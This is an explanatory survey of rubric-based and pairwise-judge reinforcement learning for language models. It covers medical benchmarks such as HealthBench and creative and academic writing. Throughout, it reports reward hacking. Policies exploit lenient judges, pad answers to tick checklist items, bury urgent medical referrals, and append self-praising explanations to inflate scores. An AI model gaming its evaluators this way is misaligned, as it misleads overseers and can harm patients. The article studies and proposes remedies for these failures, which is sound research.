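Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a 4-point deduction. If a response meets the 7-point and 3-point criteria but also triggers the deduction, its score is (7 + 3 − 4) / 15, or 0.40. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, usually written as a percentage.

HealthBench also has 34 physician-written consensus criteria that recur across many conversations. They concern whether the response gets the main decision right for the particular person. One criterion, for example, is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly instead of leaving it hard to find in the text.

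### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the training rubrics because few human-written ones existed. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. For each question, the model was given a reference answer, written by experts or stronger language models, as a substitute for expert guidance. It then listed what a response should contain and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.

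One question describes a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150 mEq as a safe first dose. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 mEq.

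The figure of 150 doesn't follow from the formula. The reference answer describes it only as prudent, yet the rubric requires it. The rubric therefore allows different wording, but where doctors disagree it has the same weakness as a single reference answer.

### Turning marks into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining the criteria. In one, explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The researchers worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

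The bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula to this patient's data but recommends giving all 780 mEq, about five times the reference dose. It meets one essential and one important criterion, so its reward is 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32.

With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The training program rescales this score to between 0 and 1. A judge could give the 780 mEq response the lowest score, since no formula requires it to reward the correct arithmetic. But an outsider can't work out how much each criterion contributed.

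### What the rubrics added

The policies trained with GRPO on 16 rollouts per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The policy trained with implicit aggregation did best, scoring up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a policy whose judge gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. This gain is relative, so a score of 24 would become about 31. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

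However, the rubrics contained information from the reference answers, which the plain judge never saw. When the researchers showed the judge the reference answer and asked for an overall score, the rubrics' advantage was small.

A further experiment separates the two influences. The researchers trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
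|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall score, no reference answer | 23.9 |
| Overall score, judge sees the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the answer into a rubric added another 4.2. The weakest rubric method scored 0.3 points higher than the judge with a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues write that it "significantly surpasses" that judge. Rubrics written by physicians were no better for training than those written by a model, although physicians had also written the test.

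The labels contributed little. In another set of runs, the score was 37.2 with the full rubrics, 38.8 without the labels, 37.2 without the pitfalls, and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. The full rubrics had led to a score of 35.9 in what appears to be the same setup, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Depending on the judge, policies scored between 25.0 and 27.9 when trained with rubrics and between 22.0 and 25.4 when trained on overall scores. The smallest judge, a 7B model, benefited most from rubrics.

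GPT-4o-mini scored the responses both during training and on HealthBench, so, as with the exam answers, the test could share the training judge's errors.

### How criteria offset one another

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious omission with several minor points. Suppose someone describes an hour of chest pain, and the rubric gives a weight of 5 to the one essential criterion, telling the person to seek emergency care. Four minor criteria have a weight of 2 each: explaining why the pain could be serious, asking about other symptoms, listing possible causes and suggesting a follow-up appointment. A response that meets all four minor criteria but never mentions emergency care scores 8, more than the 5 for a response that only tells the person to seek it.

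A reply that omits the emergency warning but meets all the minor criteria scores 8/13, or 0.62. A reply that gives the warning and explains why the pain could be serious scores 7/13, or 0.54. If a group contains two replies of each kind, GRPO gives the replies without the warning an advantage of 0.87 and the replies with it −0.87. The policy therefore becomes less likely to tell people with chest pain to seek emergency care.

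Raising the essential criterion's weight above 6 would reverse the order of these two replies, and raising it above 8 would make it outweigh all four minor criteria combined. But real rubrics have more criteria, and usually several essential ones. With the average mix of criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, one essential criterion carries about 18% of the total weight, and a reply that misses it can make up the loss by meeting two additional criteria rated "important".

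### When the judge is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined what a policy learns from such a sum. Gunjal is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from the team that proposed the method. The paper distinguishes mistakes the judge makes in marking criteria from important omissions in the rubric, which remain a problem even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

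The rubrics came from RubricHub, a 2026 dataset of rubrics written automatically from reference responses. For each of two fields, medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in reward had to come from the judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical marks, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

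Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65%, and the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini, so it wasn't limited to a small policy.

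Both judges made the same types of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The first type could occur with the bicarbonate rubric, because one important criterion requires the response to show the calculation and then note the lower, safer dose. A judge that checked only the calculation would raise the 780 mEq response's reward from 0.32 to 0.45.

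HealthBench scores showed the same difference between the judges. The model scored 21.4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without having it in the prompt. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's reward peaked, though the training judge's reward gave no sign of that peak.

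The same test shows that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had learned little of the medical rubric. It never got above 38% of the panel's reward without the rubric in its prompt, whereas the untrained model got 75% when given the rubric.

### When the rubric is incomplete

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge was wrong much less often, but the responses still got worse when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model before and after this training on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

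They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without the rubric. The last column gives the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
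| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight goes to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% goes to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

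During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains something" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. They improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, by 35 points. Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Meeting more of the rubric was associated with more false claims but not with a higher proportion of them, so some of the damage may come from saying more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether rewriting the rubrics would prevent the decline.

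Medical and science experts marked individual criteria on responses by older GPT-4 models, and the panel's marks agreed with theirs about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained model's responses with the base model's, so the preference for the base model rests on the judgments of three language models.

Their instructions may also have favoured it. The prompt required them to score a response listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises the style the rubric encouraged.

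The effect was weaker on HealthBench. On the questions where judges reached a majority both with and without the rubric, those with it preferred the trained model on 68%, and those without it preferred the base model on 57%. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* makes the rubric less predictable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculating the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly.

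In the chest-pain example, suppose the program drops two of the five criteria at each step. The emergency criterion remains in 60% of steps, and the replies with the warning then score at least 5/9, while those without it score 4/9. In the other 40% of steps, the replies without the warning score higher. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages in this group, which has two replies of each kind. The average advantage of the replies with the warning becomes 0.87 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.17, so training now favours them slightly. The example shows how dropout can weaken offsetting, though it won't reverse the order in every rubric and is least likely to in one with 30 criteria.

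The researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Without dropout, the 8B policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini on the same test rose to 72%. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

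| Model | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. The best scores during training were almost the same with and without it (31.5% and 31.2% for the 8B model). A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have lost almost nothing. But to recognise the peak, the developer would have needed the gold judge, whose fees per word were at least 20 times as high.

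The gains in medicine are also hard to separate from chance. The researchers ran only a few settings twice, including the 4B model with 50% dropout. Its second run scored 23.1, almost the same as without dropout. Effects were larger in science, where the 8B model gained 7.0 points.

Dropout is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same phrase and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the phrase goes unrewarded on only a quarter of steps. A variant called Block Dropout raises that share to half by grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. It added 0.8 points to the 8B model's medical score. For the 4B model, the reported gain of 2.8 points comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

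Neither variant can penalise a fault that no criterion covers. If the rubric has no criterion about rambling, a random selection of its criteria won't have one either.

### What a higher HealthBench score shows

Like these rewards, HealthBench has a judge check each response against a list, mostly of things the response should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria make up 76% of HealthBench's weight and 90% of RubricHub's. HealthBench-Hard shares no prompts with RubricHub's medical data, so a policy can't raise its score there by memorising answers. But it can learn to mention as many relevant things as possible, which earns points on almost any list.

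RubricHub's medical rubrics, which average about 30 criteria, can encourage this habit even when a short answer would do. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces one for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury in small children. Its 16 criteria include requirements for the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", two synonyms for the injury used at least twice each, and a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors, though another criterion requires a brief, direct statement.

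*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether what a model learns from a checklist also helps on criteria outside it. The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with a weighted sum of the checklist scores as the reward. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the model's responses on two parts of HealthBench. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not part of the training.

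When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in verbose text.

The size of the fall depends on the judge. The consensus score fell from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, was the judge, but only from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. None of these judges is a clinician, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that needs no rubric, also fell slightly after training, from 65.2% to 62.6%.

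A gain on HealthBench means that responses cover more of the points physicians listed. This still matters, because a missing fact can harm a patient. But the patient may not find the urgent point among the others, so the consensus criteria need a separate score.

### Criteria that count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. It tested the reward by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1 points from paraphrasing.

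The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria. Each dimension also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes the dimensions once, before training.

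The scores depend on how the model groups the criteria into dimensions. In the chest-pain example, suppose one dimension combines the emergency warning with the explanation of why the pain could be serious, for a weight of 7, and the other three criteria form a second dimension with a weight of 6. The reply with the warning and the explanation now scores 7/13, or 0.54, and correctly ranks above the reply without the warning, which scores 6/13, or 0.46. But a reply that gives the warning and suggests a follow-up appointment, but does nothing else, scores 0 because it completes neither dimension.

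These are the main results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

| Reward | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
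| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |

ProRubric raised the consensus score by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and did slightly better on the other criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them produced most of the gain, so how the marks are combined matters. Tripling the weight of critical criteria had no effect.

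Implicit aggregation, the simpler method that Gunjal and colleagues had preferred, did as well as ProRubric here. Mahmoud and colleagues used weighted sums, so their results probably overstate how much damage the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards* would do. But every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one on the consensus criteria.

The researchers argue that length is not the cause, because halving the limit recovered only about one point. But the shorter responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out harm from length. ProRubric with partial credit provides better evidence for their claim, since its responses were almost as long as the weighted sum's and scored ten points higher.

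Incomplete checklists also contributed. When the researchers added one fixed criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, the consensus score under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. With ProRubric it rose to 43.1. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, and the two fixes evidently complement each other. However, the added criterion is close to what the consensus criteria measure, so part of the gain may come from training on the test's own standard.

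The highest consensus score, 66.3, came from fine-tuning the untrained model on responses released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model matched ProRubric on HealthBench as a whole, but its MedQA score fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Still, the checklists used to select these responses did much less harm in that role than when a policy could keep searching for new ways to satisfy them.

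## Stories and paper sections judged by comparison

Physicians can list the points a reply about chest pain should cover, but no such list separates a good short story from a dull one. A judge can still pick the better of two stories, so some researchers reward a policy for winning such comparisons.

### Why compare two texts

A score of 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning. One judge might give it to any story without obvious faults, while another might give it only to stories it ranks among the best. When a judge compares two stories instead, it is at least clear what each is measured against.

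Comparisons also keep providing a training signal after scores no longer differ. Suppose a judge gives four stories 8 each, so the policy learns nothing from the scores. If the judge instead compares the stories in pairs and ranks them consistently, the best one beats the other three, the next beats two, and so on. Their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16.

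The average win rate in a group is always one half, because every win is another story's loss. A policy therefore can't raise its average reward by adding the same flattering sentence to every story. But it can still learn to add the sentence if the judge favors it, because stories that contain it will beat stories that don't until every story contains it. After that, the sentence no longer raises a story's win rate, but no comparison within the group trains the policy to drop it.

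Comparisons lose information too. The average win rate is one half whether all the stories are excellent or all are dreadful. Verdicts can also be circular. If a judge prefers story A to B for its plot, B to C for its style, and C to A for its dialogue, all three have the same win rate.

### One rollout as a temporary reference

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained Alibaba models to write, mostly in Chinese, using a pairwise judge. The judge reads the prompt and two responses. It starts from general writing principles, adds its own for the case, writes a critique and scores each response from 0 to 10. For two letters of condolence, it might add the principle that restraint matters more than eloquence and score the letters 7.5 and 6.8. The policy's reward depends only on which score is higher.

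Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 of these critiques. Jia and colleagues instead pick one rollout at random as a temporary reference and compare the others with it, which takes seven. Each of the others gets a reward of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and these rewards serve directly as the advantages.

A lot depends on which rollout they pick. Suppose the judge would rank the eight consistently from best to worst. If the third-best is the reference, the fourth-best gets −1, the same as the worst. If the sixth-best is the reference, the fourth-best gets 1. Over the seven other rollouts that could serve as the reference, the fourth-best would win four times and lose three times, for an average reward of 1/7. In general,

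average reward = 2 × win rate − 1

where the win rate is the share of the other rollouts that this one beats. So a random reference gives the same signal on average as all 28 comparisons, at a quarter of the cost but with much more noise. To limit the noise, the method discards a group when the verdicts are too lopsided. In a group of 16, this happens when 13 or more of them agree.

### Training the judge

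The judge had to learn from labelled preferences. Jia and colleagues started with about 200,000 in-house pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They kept about 10,000 of the writing pairs, favouring those whose two responses received very different scores from a conventional reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote critiques of 1,000 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. It gave the higher score to whichever response came first about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the 500 pairs where its scores matched the label in both orders.

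Qwen3-32B-Base was trained to imitate these critiques, then trained further with GRPO. It earned 1 for scoring the preferred response at least two points higher than the other and −1 for scoring it lower. A lead of less than two points earned half its size, so scores of 7.5 and 6.8 earned 0.35. A program can compute this reward from the stored preference, as in the exercise where a policy chose between two stored responses.

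On two in-house sets of writing preferences, the judge picked the preferred response only 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model trained on all 200,000 pairs reached 64.7% and 62.8%. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the judge's accuracy only to 59.2% and 57.6%. Jia and colleagues had stopped the judge's training early because, in the later stages, more than 95% of prompts produced groups with identical outcomes and had to be discarded.

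### A worse judge and a better writer

Jia and colleagues trained two starting models with the pairwise judge and, for comparison, with the reward model and GRPO. The maximum WritingBench score is 10. The in-house test has 211 user requests, and another reward model, trained on human annotations of earlier responses to those requests, scores the new responses.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
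|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| with the reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| with the pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| with the reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| with the pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy with the highest WritingBench score produced output that had become largely unreadable, according to Jia and colleagues, who strike out the score as a product of reward hacking. The policy had also learned to append long explanations of how well it had met the request. These made up 22% of its average response, compared with 4.5% for Writing-Zero.

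So the judge that agreed less often with the labels produced the better writer. This fits the earlier finding from mathematics that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of whether a policy will exploit it. The better result could be due to the pairwise comparison, the critique that the pairwise judge wrote before its verdict, or the different training algorithms used in the two sets of runs.

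People compared responses to 166 requests. They judged Writing-R1 better than the fine-tuned model it started from on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. They judged it better than the version trained with the reward model on 28, worse on 18 and about the same on 120. If either model had been equally likely to be preferred on each of those 46 requests without a tie, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The comparisons therefore support training with the pairwise judge over no further training, but are only weak evidence that it works better than training with the reward model.

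### What a reference from the policy can anchor

A temporary reference keeps the comparison at the right difficulty. Jia and colleagues considered reusing a good response from an earlier step, but found that it became too easy to beat as the policy improved. A fresh rollout is always about as good as the responses it is compared with.

For the same reason, it can't tie rewards to a fixed level of quality. Suppose the policy gradually starts ending its stories with a moral. Once all eight rollouts do so, the judge compares one moralising story with another, and the rewards look the same as before. To notice the change, someone would have to bring in an outside story, such as one by a person or by the policy's original version.

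A temporary reference can't be used to correct the judge either. With exam questions, an outsider can use the expert's answer to prove a verifier wrong. If a judge prefers a clumsy story to the reference, the outsider has no such proof, because the reference is only another attempt by the same policy. The judge decides the verdict, and the reference only provides a story for comparison.

### One criterion at a time

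Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used no human labels. Their judge is a frozen copy of the model they are training, usually Qwen3-4B. It compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight stories on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is coherent or the dialogue is natural. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.

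The reason for judging each criterion separately is mathematical. Suppose 13 criteria count equally in a single overall verdict. A difference in originality then has only 1/13 of the influence it would have in a verdict on originality alone, while differences in plot, pacing and the other criteria push the verdict one way or the other. When the stories are closely matched, the overall verdict carries about (1/13)², or 1/169, as much information about originality as the separate verdict would.

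Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. At step 250, for example, the weights are 1/4 for following the prompt, 1/4 for plot and 1/2 for character. A story that beats six, four and two of the others on these criteria, in that order, has a reward of

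1/4 × 6/7 + 1/4 × 4/7 + 1/2 × 2/7 = 0.50

This is the group average, so training would leave the story about as likely as before. If the same win rates were in the opposite order, the reward would be 0.64.

The timing came from runs with a single criterion, in which stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Moving on at that point is meant to capture the improvement before the policy starts to exploit the criterion. Using all 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt, although Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could recover most of the ranking with fewer.

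### The win rates

On FictionBench, a writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 compares stories by the trained and untrained models. It judges each of 40 pairs seven times, which reduces the noise in its verdicts but doesn't increase the number of stories. The table shows how often the trained 4B model won.

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Score on the whole rubric | 57.5 |
| Score, with criteria dropped at random | 65.7 |
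| Score, with criteria added gradually | 55.7 |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6 |
| Comparisons, with criteria added gradually | 73.9 |

Replacing scores with comparisons produced most of the gain. Adding the criteria gradually contributed another 4.3 points, but only when combined with comparisons. This contribution is uncertain, because three runs with the criteria in random orders reached 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, a spread of 7.1 points.

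There is better evidence that gradual addition keeps the stories varied. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's word choices are, fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps without the gradual schedule, but was still at 93% at the end of training with it. The model scored on the whole rubric repeated itself more than the untrained one and inserted stray symbols or non-English words in a few stories.

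Three frontier models also compared stories on a different benchmark. GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories in 69.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 in 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2%. But when Claude scored stories against a rubric, the average fell slightly with training, from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If they had chosen independently at that rate, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were evidently responding to something in the stories. This is good evidence that a small model's own verdicts can improve its fiction for human readers.

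However, the annotators compared the trained model only with its untrained version, and compared neither version with a human author. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model in 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained 8B model and 27.9% with the untrained 14B model, up from 12.1% and 1.8% before training.

Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to HealthBench, with 13 general criteria drawn from the benchmark's rubrics. Scores improved by 14.6% with comparisons and by 13.4% without them. They say the gap is small because a criterion such as "lists all side effects" is easy enough to check that a judge can score it reliably without a comparison. Comparisons help more with criteria such as whether a character's motives are believable.

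### Is judging easier than writing?

The method depends on a model being able to recognise a better story than it can usually write. Motwani and colleagues argue that a writer has to search a huge number of possible stories, while a judge only has to assess the ones it is given. Originality makes the search harder because the writer must move away from familiar solutions without losing quality.

They define the advantage of judging as the quality of the story a model picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single attempt. For two stories, this gain is

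gain = difference in quality × (chance of picking the better one − 1/2)

if the difference and the chance are the same for every pair. Suppose the stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. Picking then gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 over taking a story at random. Under idealised assumptions, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small training step on the judge's win rates improves quality in proportion to this gain.

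The judge therefore only has to be better than chance on the stories the policy currently writes. This would explain how a judge with an accuracy of 57% could be useful. The formula also implies that training stalls if the stories become too similar in quality or if the judge can no longer tell which are better. If the judge starts to prefer the worse stories, the gain is negative and training makes the writing worse.

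To measure the gain, the researchers had a model choose the best of several of its own stories by pairwise comparison, and GPT-5.2 compared the chosen story with a single attempt. The chosen story won more than half the time even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B one. But the wins depend on GPT-5.2's judgments, so if GPT-5.2 and Qwen are both biased toward a certain kind of prose, the test counts choosing that prose as skill.

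### Judges and expert prose

Researchers at Meta tested LLM judges against human experts in work they called "unslop", after "slop", the common word for low-quality machine text. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement. A judge then compared the replacement with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

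The judges preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. They saw each pair in both orders, and the replacements had to stay within about 15% of the original's length, so position and length probably don't explain the preference. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the machine's version scored higher every time.

If the original was the better text in every pair, these judges picked the better one only 15.4% to 36.5% of the time. The gain from picking would be negative, and training on their verdicts would move a policy away from expert writing. That assumption may not hold, since published introductions can be bad and a model may well improve on some of them. But a rubric under which the originals never win a majority would be hard to defend as a measure of good academic prose.

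According to Meta, the rubrics rewarded breadth and fluency and penalised authors for deliberate omissions, a problem similar to the one with medical checklists. An author may choose to leave a minor result out of an introduction, but a judge that checks for coverage marks the omission as a gap.

One blogger who drafts essays with Claude found an even larger disagreement in a blind test. He preferred human-written text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while an LLM judge did so in 5%. He was one reader, and in a related test he recognised some of the human paragraphs, so his figures are weak evidence about readers in general. But unlike Meta's comparison, his test had a person make the same choice between human and machine prose as the LLM judge.

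These results don't contradict the human preference for Motwani and colleagues' stories. Two drafts by a 4B model may differ in whether the plot makes sense, which a judge of the same size can often notice. An expert's introduction and a fluent imitation both make sense, and they may differ by an omission or a change of emphasis that only someone who knows the subject would value. Judging such stories may therefore be easier than writing them, while judging an introduction may be just as hard as writing one.

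### Using the originals to correct the grader

Meta's remedy is called reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR). It takes the expert's text as the better one and changes the grader until the grader agrees:

1. Collect passages by experts, and have a model write its own version of each.
2. Have a model write grading rubrics, and score both versions against them.
3. Where the model's version scores higher, revise the instructions for writing rubrics, and repeat until the experts' passages come out ahead.
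4. Train the policy on the resulting rubrics, then look for weaknesses in its new writing and revise the instructions again.

The policy's reward is still a rubric score. The comparison with the expert takes place earlier, when the researchers decide which rubrics to trust.

A preliminary check used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for revising the instructions and five for validation. On the validation papers, the human versions scored 4.2 points lower than the model's before revision and 2.76 points higher after seven rounds. This shows that the instructions can transfer to papers outside the revision set, though five papers is a small sample. It doesn't show that the new rubrics measure quality, because any consistent difference between the experts' writing and the model's, such as punctuation habits, would help to separate them.

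Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 scored the results on scales where human writing counts as 10. For paper sections, the best version of the policy scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. For stories, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best frontier model tested scored 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6's own articles scored 7.9. Meta attributes this weaker result partly to the limits of the judge used in training.

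The rubrics for these scores came from the same process that supplied the reward. According to Novaknown, the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics are "still potentially biased towards our model". *Aligning Autoresearch*, a longer Meta paper from October 2026, presents the method as a way to make research agents communicate better.

### What 38 human judgements can support

Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, claimed when announcing the work that they had "solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence for this claim is 38 blind judgements. In 18, the researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the researchers' own papers, and preferred the trained model's 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model's 19 times.

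The training very probably made the writing better in these readers' eyes, since luck can't plausibly explain such lopsided results. The size of the improvement is uncertain. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's win rate is about 65% to 99% for paper sections and 75% to almost 100% for stories.

Researchers are well placed to judge an introduction to their own paper, but these researchers also wanted the method to work. They may have recognised which model was which even with the labels hidden, because they knew that the untrained model often wrote introductions that attempted to cover the whole paper. Several of the 18 judgements may also have come from the same person, which would make them weaker evidence than 18 independent opinions.

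More importantly, all 38 judgements compare the trained policy with the same model before training. None compares it with an expert or a frontier model, so only the learned rubrics support the claim that its paper sections come close to human quality. A stronger test would have researchers in the same field, who had no part in the project, compare unlabelled copies of the expert's original and the trained model's version.

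### Whose taste the policy learns

Writing-Zero trained its judge on a company's preference labels, after filtering them with a reward model trained on the same labels. The filter favoured pairs in which the reward model scored one response clearly higher, so disputed pairs, where taste matters most, probably had less influence on the judge. The style of the early critiques came from Claude.

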